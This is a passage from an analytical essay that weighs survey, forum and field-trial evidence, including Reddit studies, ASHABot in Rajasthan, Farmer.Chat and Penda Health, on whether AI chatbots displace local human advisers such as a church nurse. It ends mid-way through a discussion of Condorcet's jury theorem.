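The nurse loses influence to an AI only if it answers a question she would otherwise have answered, or if its answer changes how much weight the person gives hers. Many of the questions people ask an AI would otherwise have gone to a search engine. KFF found that 68 percent of American adults had used one for health advice in the past year, and that 80 percent had asked a health professional. A mother who moves a health search from Google to ChatGPT does not reduce the nurse's influence. Search engines and chatbots are also merging. Six in ten American adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so even people who have never opened a chatbot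 may be getting health advice from AI.

Others ask AI first and then consult a person. Among people who had asked AI about physical health, 58 percent said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. They make up about 17 percent of all adults, while another 12 percent asked AI and did not follow up. Some of that 12 percent would not have seen a doctor anyway, because people have always dealt with many minor complaints without one. But 16 percent of adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek care at all. If AI often told people they didn't need care, they would visit doctors less without feeling that they had replaced them.

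People may also turn to AI when they have nobody to ask. About a fifth of people who use AI for health questions said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and about as many said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38 percent gave that second reason, compared with 6 percent of those aged 50 and over. In Britain, AdviceUK reports that 31 percent of people who had sought free, independent advice had, for at least one problem, failed to get help, waited over a month or were still waiting. AdviceUK represents these services and wants more funding for them, but long waits for free advice are plausible.

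Doctors and advice services are professionals, whereas the nurse advises the congregation as an acquaintance. For people who lack acquaintances they can ask, the most direct evidence is a small online survey, *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). It asked 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about mental health, relationships, and gender and sexual health. It presented 15 specific scenarios and let people explain in their own words why they would or would not use a chatbot. One of the main influences on their use was whether they had supportive people around them or could afford professional help. Some felt that a chatbot might be less biased against them than the people they knew offline.

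A gay man deciding whom to come out to would never raise it with a local opinion leader who is hostile to gay people. She has no influence over that decision, so AI displaces nobody when he asks it for advice, and her hostility may even be why he needed another source.

The survey doesn't support the idea that having few people to ask is enough to send someone to a chatbot. The LGBTQ+ participants used chatbots less than the others did, by about 8.5 percentage points in an average scenario, and some said they stayed away because of chatbots' excessive agreeableness or the effect on their own thinking. The comparison group had only 13 people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from 18.6 points less to 0.5 points more).

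A larger group may know people they could ask but prefer not to ask them certain questions. In the Uswitch survey, 17 percent of British adults said they had told an AI something they had never told another person, and 12 percent said one reason they confided in AI was that they did not want to burden people. The nurse at church is a poor choice for a question about an affair, for example, because everyone knows her. People may therefore be asking AI questions that they previously asked no one.

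A few surveys come closer to measuring displacement itself. Of the British adults who use AI for personal guidance, 54 percent found it more helpful than friends and family, and another 30 percent found the two equally helpful. Those who found AI more helpful are only about 11 percent of all adults, and people who found it useless have probably stopped using it and so aren't counted. *One in six Brits have chosen an AI chatbot over a friend for advice* (Ingham, 2026) reports a survey for the greeting-card company thortful. The survey question is the right one because it concerns a choice between a chatbot and a friend, but someone who preferred the chatbot once and a friend fifty times would still count among the one in six.

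People's impressions of how AI affects their relationships are mixed. In the Uswitch survey, 21 percent of AI users said they now open up more to friends and family, and 16 percent said less. Pew Research Center found that 6 percent of American adults think chatbots help their relationships, 7 percent think they hurt them, and 35 percent think they do neither. If AI were pulling many people away from their friends, one might expect more of them to have noticed, but someone who gradually stops asking a neighbour about gardening may not think of it as a change in the relationship.

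### Did people stop asking strangers?

Hardly anyone records what people ask their friends, so most statistical work on whether AI replaces human advice has used public forums, where records go back many years. The results disagree. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites a study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, which found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell 25 percent relative to other websites after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Xue and colleagues estimated an average fall of 14 percent on the same site, though an earlier version of their study estimated 2.6 percent. Gao and Hahn found a fall of about 8 percent in 17 advice communities on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion groups. Burtch, Lee and Chen found no decline in Reddit's groups for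 software developers.

It is hard in all such studies to know what would have happened without ChatGPT. Gao and Hahn compared each community with itself a year earlier. If a community had been losing 8 percent of its posts every year since 2017 because its members were getting bored, this comparison would show an 8 percent fall after ChatGPT's launch, just as it would after any other date in that period.

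Ibrahim and Zaki instead compared two kinds of community over the same months. They took 26 groups that give factual advice, on subjects such as law, personal finance and medicine, where a chatbot could answer the question directly. Their comparison was 90 hobby groups such as those for knitting and houseplants, where people mostly post photographs and chat. They counted posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and from December 2022 to May 2023, using the same calendar months so that seasonal swings would not matter. In simplified form, their estimate is

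$$\delta = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}})$$

where $A$ is the average logarithm of monthly posts in the advice groups and $H$ is the same for the hobby groups. If posts fall by 10 percent in both, perhaps because Reddit as a whole has become less popular, then $\delta$ is zero. If they fall by 10 percent in the advice groups alone, $\delta$ is about −0.105, which converts back to a fall of 10 percent.

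They found that advice posts rose 5.1 percent relative to hobby posts. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4 percent to a rise of about 14 percent, so the result is consistent with no change but not with a fall of 8 percent or more.

This comparison assumes that advice groups and hobby groups would have grown at the same rate without ChatGPT, which nobody can observe. Ibrahim and Zaki checked the assumption by repeating the whole analysis at 66 earlier dates, which they call placebo dates. For example, one can pretend that ChatGPT came out in mid-2018 and compare the first half of 2018 with the first half of 2019. Since ChatGPT didn't launch then, the estimated effect should be zero, and any other result shows how much the two growth rates differ for other reasons.

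For the advice groups, the placebo estimates averaged almost exactly zero, which is reassuring. But the check undermined the result for a third kind of group, where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as the group that explains things as if to a five-year-old. Posts there fell 18 percent relative to hobby groups after ChatGPT's launch, and a fall that large would happen by chance about twice in a thousand times if the two kinds of group had otherwise been moving together. However, the placebo dates also showed an average fall of 18 percent, and all 66 of them showed some fall. The curiosity groups had been shrinking at that rate relative to hobby groups for at least five years.

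Ibrahim and Zaki also say that their design can reliably detect only a fall of about 14 percent or more, which is compatible with the advice result. If the true change were a fall of 8 percent, their study would have a good chance of missing it, meaning that the interval would include zero. But it would seldom show a rise of 5 percent, which is what they found.

A more serious worry is that the interval doesn't account for drift. At the placebo dates, the estimates for advice groups ranged from a fall of about 12 percent to a rise of about 10 percent. Perhaps the advice groups were already rising in 2023 and ChatGPT held them back. But that rise could hide a true fall of 8.3 percent only if the advice groups were gaining on the hobby groups by nearly 15 percent that year, and no placebo date shows a gain that large. The 66 dates overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 66 separate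 checks. The limit of 3.4 percent looks too precise, but a fall as large as Gao and Hahn's seems unlikely in these groups.

The studies of Stack Overflow may still be right. Drift could have produced their numbers, but Ibrahim and Zaki did not measure drift on Stack Overflow. It is also plausible that programmers moved to AI sooner than others, since they can run its code and see whether it works, whereas someone with a legal problem may not learn for months that the advice was bad.

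### What the forums leave open

The first six months after ChatGPT's launch were also very early to look for an effect, so Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the comparison for 2024 and 2025, when about 40 percent of working-age Americans had used generative AI. They found that advice posts had risen 24 percent relative to hobby posts. They do not attribute the rise to ChatGPT. During those years Google had begun licensing Reddit's content and had changed its search results, and either could have affected how many people came to Reddit with questions. But ChatGPT could have caused a large fall in advice posts during this rise only if something else had added a great many of them.

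Some of the posts could have been written by AI. To check, Ibrahim and Zaki ran AI-detection software on about 274,000 posts. The AI-written share had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice groups than in hobby groups. That difference would have had to be about 5 points for an 8 percent fall in human-written posts to be consistent with the results. For three of the four AI models they used to calibrate the detector, the upper end of the estimate exceeds that threshold, so the check doesn't firmly rule out such a fall.

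They also tested about 224,000 comments, where Reddit users give their answers. A member who pastes in a chatbot's reply acts as a relay, like the nurse, but looks like a helpful stranger. They found no extra rise in AI-written comments in the advice groups. However, the detectors could reliably recognise comments from only two of the four models they tried, and would presumably miss an AI's answer that someone had put in her own words. The result is therefore evidence against wholesale pasting by users of some models, but only weak evidence against relaying in general.

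Groups where people go for sympathy more than facts, such as those for grief and relationship trouble, are the closest thing on Reddit to talking with a friend, but the study's evidence is weakest for them. At the placebo dates they had gained an average of about 11 percent a year on the hobby groups, while after ChatGPT's launch they fell by about 2 percent. AI may not have caused this change, because the groups had already recovered from their earlier decline by late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and their placebo estimates vary so widely that the launch figure is well within the range. Ibrahim and Zaki tried to correct for the earlier drift and found the corrections either biased or too imprecise to use.

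Even a perfect study of Reddit would only partly show whether people now ask AI instead of people they know, such as members of their church. Advice on Reddit comes from strangers, who don't risk their standing with their neighbours if they are wrong and have no first-hand knowledge of the local clinic. Post counts also miss people who only read. If a hundred people used to read an old thread about asthma and vaccines for each person who started a new one, all hundred could switch to ChatGPT without changing the number of posts. The number of posts could also stay steady while the questions change, if people take easy questions to AI and post more of the harder ones, or questions about what the AI said.

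Forum use could mislead in either direction about whether people still ask those they know. Asking a friend is usually easier than writing a post and waiting for replies, which suggests that friends should lose fewer questions to AI than forums do. But forums are anonymous, so they already offer the privacy that draws some people to AI, which a nurse they know cannot offer. The Reddit study is therefore weak evidence on this question. It seems reasonable for it to lower one's confidence in rapid, general substitution, but barely change one's view about embarrassing questions that people used to take to someone they knew.

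### Getting comfortable with a chatbot

AI could make people less inclined to seek a local opinion leader's advice, or less inclined to follow it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial from Google DeepMind, is relevant to the first possibility. Its 992 participants discussed set relationship topics, such as how to repair a strained friendship, with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand.

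Before and after the five days, participants rated how comfortable they were asking four kinds of adviser. Afterwards, they were most comfortable asking the chatbot. After adjusting for initial ratings, people whose chatbot knew nothing about them rated friends 0.62 points lower than the chatbot, subject experts 0.66 lower and acquaintances 1.26 lower. These gaps are sizeable, roughly as many standard deviations as points by the researchers' measure. Most people's local opinion leaders are among their acquaintances.

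Akbulut and colleagues also report that comfort with asking people fell over the five days, except among those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile. But every participant used AI. Without a comparison group that spent the week discussing relationships with a person, or not discussing them at all, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall came from the chatbot. Five days of thinking about boundaries and strained friendships might make anyone a little warier of confiding in friends.

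The comparison between the groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to them at random. People whose chatbot had the profile were 0.30 points more comfortable asking an expert than those whose chatbot had no information about them, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect for asking friends. So a chatbot's design can apparently affect how willing people are to consult a human. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot reciting facts from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. This explanation is speculative, but it would be useful to know whether it is right, because memory of past conversations is the more natural way to build an AI advisor and it did not have the same effect.

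Participants in every group also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful over the trial, which may help explain why surveys find more trust in AI among people who use it. In the KFF poll, 69 percent of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount for health information, compared with 18 percent of people who had not. The Reuters Institute found that 44 percent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of everyone else. Much of the gap must arise because people who trust AI are more likely to try it. But if trust also grows with use, as it seemed to in the trial, some of today's sceptics will come to trust AI once they start using it, and polls of the general public will understate how far AI advice could spread.

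### How much the advice counts

Deference means adopting a belief because a source holds it, without checking the reasons. People often defer to a nurse, and often sensibly. They seem less sure of their ability to judge what AI tells them. In a KFF survey, 80 percent of people were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from a doctor, and 77 percent when it came from family and friends, but only 56 percent when it came from an AI chatbot. Someone who can't judge an AI's answer might reasonably ignore it or check it with a person, but might also just accept it. In the Uswitch survey, 18 percent of British adults, and 40 percent of Generation Z, said they had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion.

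Experiments give some idea of when people follow AI advice. Akbulut and colleagues summarise work by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. They also cite Landes and colleagues, who varied the quality of the reasons an AI gave for its moral advice and found that few people adopted advice with bad reasons. This suggests that people examined the reasons instead of simply deferring to the AI. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, in which people rated the same supportive message as less helpful once they knew an AI had written it.

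How much people follow an AI does not settle how much the nurse loses, however. Psychologists commonly measure the weight of a piece of advice by how far it moves someone from her first answer:

$$w = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose the mother guesses that 200 in 1,000 children run a fever after the vaccine. The nurse says 100, and the mother settles on 150. She has moved halfway to the nurse's figure, so her own guess and the nurse's advice each have a weight of 0.5.

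Now an AI advisor joins in and says 60. The mother's final answer is a weighted average of the three numbers:

$$\text{final answer} = w_{\text{own}} \times 200 + w_{\text{nurse}} \times 100 + w_{\text{AI}} \times 60$$

If the AI gets a weight of 0.4 and all of it comes from the nurse's share, her weight drops to 0.1 and the mother's final estimate is 134. If it comes from the weight on the mother's own guess instead, the nurse keeps her 0.5 and the final estimate is 94. An experiment that measured only the AI's weight would yield 0.4 in both cases, although the nurse loses most of her influence in the first and none in the second. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to give people both kinds of adviser, vary each one's advice independently, and compare the nurse's weight with her weight when she advises alone.

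The closest survey evidence comes from AdviceUK, which asked people what they would do if an AI tool contradicted a free, independent advice service. Forty-seven percent said they would follow the service and 12 percent said they would follow the AI. This probably overstates the preference for human advice, because the poll was for an organisation of human advisers, the advisers are trained, and people answering a survey may be more loyal to them than people who already have an AI's answer on the screen. The question also covers only cases where people can get both answers, and nearly a third of those who had sought free advice had struggled to get any for at least one of their problems.

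## Which parts of the opinion leader's role AI can take over

AI can already do two of the nurse's five jobs fairly well. It can pass on news and fit general advice to a particular person. There is much less evidence that it can vouch for a claim, make a practice respectable among neighbours, or carry local experience back to the clinic. But if people can check an AI's record for themselves, they may care less whether anybody vouches for its answers.

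Most of the field evidence comes from Africa and India, where AI is used alongside farm advisers, health workers and clinicians. These people hold formal positions, so they are not strictly opinion leaders. But they advise people face to face, often in their own villages, and researchers can observe their work far more easily than informal conversations, such as a nurse chatting after church.

### News and local advice

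Governments and charities employ extension workers to advise farmers, but in many developing regions each worker has more than a thousand farmers to serve, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026). Digital Green, a non-profit that earlier spread farming advice through videos, built an AI app called Farmer.Chat to help. Users can type or record a question, or send a photograph of a sick plant. *Farmer.Chat* (2024) describes 8,805 users in Kenya, with extension workers as the first of four groups. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* reports over a million users in five countries. O'Reilly's *Generative AI for Farming* notes that Digital Green originally designed the app for extension workers, but that farmers increasingly used it directly. A tool built for advisers can therefore let farmers bypass them, even if nobody planned it.

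It is less clear that farmers have stopped asking people. For its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), 60 Decibels phoned 450 Kenyan users picked at random from Digital Green's records. One man said, "I don't go asking people for farming advice." Another said he confirmed the app's recommendations with his local farm-supply dealer before applying them. 87 percent said they could not easily find a good alternative to the app, which suggests that it gave many of them advice they had lacked.

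In the month before the interview, 79 percent of users had also passed the app's advice on, and about a third of those had told more than ten people. The app may have made them opinion leaders, or they may always have given a lot of advice and now get some of it from an AI. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell which. Half of the users had been to a university or polytechnic, so they are also a poor guide to what other farmers would do.

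The app can adapt its advice to what a farmer tells it. One man asked which maize to plant and got an answer based on his altitude. But some of the less satisfied users wanted more local advice, and some facts are not in any database. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, describes seaweed farmers in Bali who kept their traditional spacing although a local programme recommended a different one. The recommended spacing would have raised their yields but lowered their profits. That programme was run by people, so local human advisors can give bad advice too. An AI that asked about costs might have done better, but a neighbour who had tried the new spacing would have known that it lowered profits.

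Surveys may also exaggerate how closely people follow AI advice. Two thirds of the farmers said they had taken concrete action because of their last question to Farmer.Chat. 60 Decibels compared these actions with the app's answers, which neither the farmers nor the interviewers had in front of them. Only 49 percent of the actions at least partly matched the advice. Some farmers may have sensibly adapted the advice to their land, and others may have misremembered it.

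Better evidence should come from two randomised trials. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes one in 600 Kenyan villages, which will measure knowledge, farming practices, yields and income. The other, in 317 Ethiopian villages, is more useful for studying displacement. According to *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, extension workers in two of the trial's three groups learn to use the app, and the researchers encourage those in one of the two to sign farmers up as well. Comparing these two groups could show what changes when farmers can get advice without going through an extension worker, if someone asks the farmers whom they now consult.

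### Reasons to believe the advice

Vouching works because it gives the listener a reason to think the advice is sound. Suppose the mother thinks a new vaccine is as likely as not to suit her daughter. The nurse would recommend it for 90 percent of the children it suits and, by mistake, for 10 percent of those it does not. Once the nurse recommends it, the mother should be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 90\%$$

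confident that it suits her daughter. An AI with the same error rates would justify the same confidence, even though it has nothing to lose. But the mother has to know the error rates. She can guess the nurse's, because someone who has to face the congregation every Sunday is unlikely to be careless. For the AI, she needs to have seen its record or to trust somebody who has.

A trial in Rajasthan shows people using both routes. India's ASHAs are community health workers who visit households in their own villages. In 2024, researchers gave 20 of them a WhatsApp chatbot that answers health questions from approved documents. The 107-day study, *ASHABot* (2024), also involved 15 of the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs. The health workers sent 1,761 messages, 555 of them from one woman. Two doctors who reviewed samples of the bot's answers rated about 94 and 85 percent of them accurate.

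The health workers began by asking the bot questions they could already answer. It did well, so they gradually checked it less. They also trusted it partly because its welcome messages named the state health ministry, and one woman said that "whatever the government says is correct". They said that if the bot and their supervisor disagreed, they would be more inclined to believe the bot. Some remembered supervisors making mistakes, such as giving a woman a deworming drug three months too early in her pregnancy.

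Their behavior was less clear-cut. The researchers interviewed only the more active users, and just one reported that the bot had contradicted what she knew. It recommended taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, but she believed in taking them at night after food. She asked her supervisor, who agreed with her, and she kept her view, although the researchers say the bot was right. On another occasion the bot listed helping victims of violence among her duties, and she dismissed that too.

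Having a reputation to protect gives an adviser a reason to be careful before she speaks, but it can also discourage her from admitting ignorance or correcting herself. Some supervisors ignored questions they could not answer because they feared that colleagues would judge them. The bot answered "I don't know" to 16 percent of health questions, and the health workers trusted it more for doing so. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check its clinicians' work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next and could find it uncomfortable to take it back, so Penda moved the check earlier.

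### Making a practice respectable

None of these field studies shows an AI making a practice acceptable among neighbours on its own. The nearest case is again from Rajasthan, where two women were refusing a contraceptive injection. They had heard that it disrupted other women's periods, and they feared it would leave them infertile. Their health worker asked the bot, explained its answer and showed it to them on her phone. Both women came for the injection the next morning.

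This is an impressive result for one conversation, but the women's problem was that they lacked a fact. We can't tell from the story what an AI could do for a woman who knows the injection is safe but worries about what her mother-in-law will think. The women also got the answer from a person they knew. To isolate the AI's effect, researchers could have it recommend some practices that neighbours can see, such as a new way of planting, and others that they can't, such as taking a tablet at home. If people still need their neighbours' approval, the AI should have less success with the visible practices.

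Designers have tried to give AI some of the advantages of homophily. The Rajasthan bot's display name means "a female friend of ASHAs", and the researchers changed its translation software after pilot users found its Hindi "too pure". *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* similarly criticizes general models as too formal to win farmers' trust. A familiar manner may make a question easier to ask, but it doesn't give the bot personal experience of the injection, and it can also confuse people. A few health workers thought a human was replying, and one typed a question about menstruation but deleted it because she assumed that the man who had introduced her to the bot would read it.

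### Carrying experience back

The same bot was also designed to collect local knowledge from supervisors. It forwarded them the questions it could not answer, and once three had replied, it combined their replies into one answer for the health worker. Over the 107 days, the bot forwarded 264 questions and sent the supervisors 6,915 prompts asking for help, but it obtained only 19 combined answers. These took more than two days on average, and by then the health workers had usually found the answer some other way.

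The supervisors had good reasons for not replying. Nobody paid them for it, and the health workers sometimes left out whether the patient was a mother or a newborn, which the supervisors could have asked in person. One supervisor looked up the symptoms of ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb, but never sent the answer because it was too long to summarise. In a weekly meeting, she might have told the health workers what she had learned.

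The feedback channel worked better when checking answers was somebody's job. During the pilot, field staff asked the bot 374 questions and marked nine of its answers as inaccurate. Three of those errors came from inconsistencies in government documents, including one about dosage, and the team added corrected answers that doctors had verified. Staff can therefore report experience back to an AI, as the nurse does to the clinic. But the nurse does this while talking to people anyway, whereas someone has to organise and pay for staff to do it for an AI.

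### A familiar voice with a model's words

In southern Malawi, a farmer support agent named Patrick Napanja takes a smartphone with an AI app to farmers who have no devices of their own. In Mshale's *How AI is helping some small scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025), he says that he used to be unable to answer some of their questions, but now he turns to the app. The farmers can see that he is relaying its answers. Agents like him each look after 150 to 200 farmers and try to meet them weekly in village groups, where waiting for the app to respond can take up most of an hour.

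The health worker with the contraceptive injection was also open about reading answers off a phone, and doing so seems to have helped her. Given Rogers's warning about leaders who start to look like agency staff, one would expect it to reduce an adviser's influence. A single case of two women being persuaded is weak evidence against that, but an AI's answer may strengthen the influence of an adviser whom people already trust, at least while they can't easily ask the AI themselves.

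It is more troubling when an opinion leader passes on an AI's advice without saying where it came from. Suppose an AI gives bad advice five times in a hundred, and a nurse who thinks about each answer would catch three of the five. A mother who assumes the nurse has checked expects two errors in a hundred. If the nurse merely repeats what she read, the mother gets five, and she can't tell from the nurse's voice. The nurse will still take the blame if the advice goes wrong, so she is risking her reputation on advice she has not examined.

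The clinicians at Penda Health were not relays in this sense. Their AI tool reads the notes during a consultation and shows a green, yellow or red light. Clinicians have to look at a red warning but don't have to follow it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinical officers, the mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Patients had agreed to take part but never saw the tool's screen. Those whose clinician used the tool were exactly as satisfied as the others.

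The panel of experts who reviewed 1,000 red warnings considered 92 percent of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57 percent, and not at all in 23 percent. The panel judged the clinician's response justified in only 28 percent of cases, which suggests that clinicians were not usually setting the advice aside because they knew something the AI did not. Since they ignored the advice altogether in only 232 cases, most of the 716 responses that the panel faulted must have involved following at least some of it. An adviser's own judgement is valuable when it adds something, but here it often seems to have meant following only part of a sound warning.

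The tool's effect on patients was small or absent. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, but the 95 percent interval runs from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes appropriate when the clinician had the AI. In an earlier comparison of 39,849 visits at Penda, Korom and colleagues found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with the AI, but no significant difference in how many patients reported feeling better. Penda ran that study with OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. Both studies tested GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better.

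A clinician can also adopt an AI's standards without repeating its words. In the earlier study, the share of visits in which the clinician's first notes triggered a red light fell from 45 to 35 percent, apparently because clinicians had learned what the AI would flag. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who, using her stethoscope, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect that a specialist then confirmed. She credits the AI with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed. Someone studying influence would find it hard to say how much of Njeri's advice to the infant's mother was her own, or how much of her advice next year will be.

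### How often people pass AI text on unchanged

The best measure of relaying comes from an experiment on political discussion, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026). They recruited 711 Americans to discuss a divisive topic online in small groups, for four rounds of three minutes. After each round, people could move to another group. In some sessions, an AI suggested a new message every time somebody in the group posted, and participants could send, edit or ignore the suggestion. One version of the AI argued firmly for the participant's own view, while the other also acknowledged the rest of the group's views.

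AI wrote 45.1 percent of messages in the sessions with the first version and 37.0 percent with the second. When people used a suggestion, they sent it unchanged 96.3 percent of the time. Between 18 and 26 percent of participants never used a suggestion, and over 70 percent used one for fewer than half of their messages. But the people who relied most on the AI also posted the most, so a minority of heavy users was enough to make AI text a large share of the conversation.

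These figures probably overstate how much a local opinion leader would relay. The participants were anonymous strangers with a three-minute time limit and no reputation to protect. The suggestions also started from opinions the participants had already given in a survey, so they could send one unchanged to save effort, without deferring to the AI. Only 6.4 percent of participants changed their stance. The experiment does show that when a ready-made message is good enough, hardly anyone edits it. If the nurse uses an AI to draft her replies to the congregation's group chat, it would be optimistic to count on her edits to catch its mistakes.

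With the more conciliatory AI, people's messages became more positive, including the ones they wrote themselves, and people sorted themselves less by opinion. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how far people group with those who agree with them, the score fell by 0.135 over the four rounds, but it hardly changed in sessions without AI. When Huq and colleagues simply told people to be conciliatory, they detected no effect on the groups. An AI that drafts messages can therefore change how a community talks even where it changes few opinions, and its slant can also matter.

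Talking to an AI can also affect a person's later conversations, even if they don't paste in anything it wrote. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss a social issue with a chatbot and then with another person. Those whose chatbot had consistently opposed them were more likely to change their opinion during the human discussion. Those whose chatbot had agreed with them used more agreeable language with their human partner.

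### Who vouches for the AI

People partly learn from each other whether to trust AI. Among the Farmer.Chat users in the 60 Decibels survey, 26 percent had first heard of the app from friends or family, slightly more than from social media. Friends, family and community members were also their most trusted source of farming information, named by 45 percent, while 33 percent named extension workers. In the Rajasthan study, many health workers said their supervisors had encouraged them to use the bot. Health workers outside the study sent it questions through colleagues who were taking part, and one woman played its answer aloud to 16 or 17 others.

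*How Does Generative AI Reshape Chinese Patients' Perceptions of Medical Authority?* used a survey of 607 people and 30 interviews in China, and found that trust in AI came both from how capable people thought it was and from the legitimacy others gave it. This fits what happened in Rajasthan, where the bot's accuracy and the ministry's name both mattered. If so, local opinion leaders have some control over how fast AI displaces them. A nurse who tells the congregation that the AI is usually right about vaccines gives it legitimacy, and people may ask her less afterwards.

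Bu, Melatos and Evans (2025), in *How trust networks shape students' opinions*, modelled how such influence might work. Each simulated student holds a belief about how good an AI tool is, in the form of a probability for every level of quality from 0 to 1. Those who use the tool first update their belief on the score it earns them. Then all students move towards the average belief of the friends they trust:

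$$\text{new belief} = \text{own belief} + 0.25 \times (\text{friends' average} - \text{own belief})$$

For example, if a student thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the tool's quality is 0.8, and her friends put the chance at 20 percent on average, she changes her estimate to 50 percent.

In a simulated group of ten who all trusted each other, everyone eventually judged the tool's quality correctly, even those who never used it. But one member with a fixed, wrong opinion was enough to prevent this. The others' estimates then moved back and forth forever between his and the true value, because the evidence pulled them one way and he pulled them the other. Real people would presumably stop listening to someone who was always wrong, which the model does not allow. Still, the result shows how one respected sceptic could keep a congregation from settling on a good AI, and how one enthusiast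 could keep it from giving up on a bad one.

AI can also weaken an expert's influence. MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* reports an experiment in which patients became less certain when an AI disagreed with a doctor. The effect was especially strong among people who already believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. How much an AI can undermine a doctor's advice therefore depends on what people already believe about machines, and friends and family presumably help to shape those beliefs.

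### The next opinion leader, or only a tool

Amelia Burke-Garcia and Rebecca Soskin Hicks argue that AI is the natural next step in opinion leadership. In *Introducing "Health Communication AI"*, they trace leaders' influence to credibility, which comes from perceived expertise and trustworthiness and from emotional closeness. Social media influencers have this credibility with followers they have never met, so physical presence cannot be essential to it. The two writers cite a Google study in which actors playing patients, and specialist doctors, rated an AI above primary care doctors for empathy, perceived honesty and accuracy. And an AI can talk to millions of people at once, which no human health worker can do. (Hicks appears among OpenAI's staff on the later Penda study.)

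The argument is strongest where people have nobody good to ask. It is weaker on trust, because an actor's rating of how honest a chatbot seems is weak evidence of what a real patient would think of it after bad advice. The example of influencers also supports the argument less than it seems to, because influencers lose their reputation and following if enough followers feel cheated.

*Changing medical authority in the age of patient access* takes the opposing view. It argues that even an AI that scores around 90 percent on questions testing empathy and ethics remains a tool, and that people must interpret its outputs and take responsibility for them. It also argues that a clinician's authority will rest increasingly on judgement and on practical help, such as getting a patient through a fragmented health system.

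The objection that an AI advisor has nothing at stake can mean that people will not trust it, or that they should not have to rely on it. The first claim looks doubtful, since health workers in Rajasthan came to trust a chatbot within weeks, although a ministry's name helped. The second is harder to dismiss. If a nurse recommends a vaccine and it harms a girl, the girl's mother can confront the nurse, who could lose her standing in her church. A company that sells an AI advisor can also be held accountable for its mistakes, through lawsuits and lost customers, but one child's bad reaction hardly affects a company with a billion users. The company has more reason to worry about frequent or public errors than about the one that matters to this family.

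Shared stakes are even harder to replace. The nurse's advice is persuasive partly because she has daughters and would make the same choice for them. An AI could report that most nurses vaccinate their children, which is useful evidence, but the mother may want to hear from this nurse what she did.

Even if AI takes over only the easier jobs, it could make opinion leaders less effective at the harder ones. People may learn whom to trust by asking small questions and seeing how the answers turn out. If the mother takes all her small questions to an AI, she will have less reason to trust the nurse on a large one. The little evidence available does not show this happening. In Rajasthan, where health workers had moved many of their basic questions to the bot, the researchers found no loss of authority among the supervisors, who were mostly glad to get fewer questions. But that study lasted only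 three and a half months, and the supervisors kept their authority partly because it came with their job, while the nurse's authority does not come with hers.

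## Shared errors when many people consult the same few models

A mother choosing between a nurse's advice and an AI's only needs to consider which is right more often, but when a whole town switches to AI advice, it also matters whether people's mistakes coincide. The usual starting point is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. In its original form, as *Jury Theorems* sets it out, a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance $p$ of choosing the correct answer, and $p$ is above one half. The voters are also independent, meaning that learning that one of them is right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and with enough voters the majority is almost certain to be right.

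For an odd number of voters $n$, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{h=m}^{n} \binom{n}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{n-h}$$

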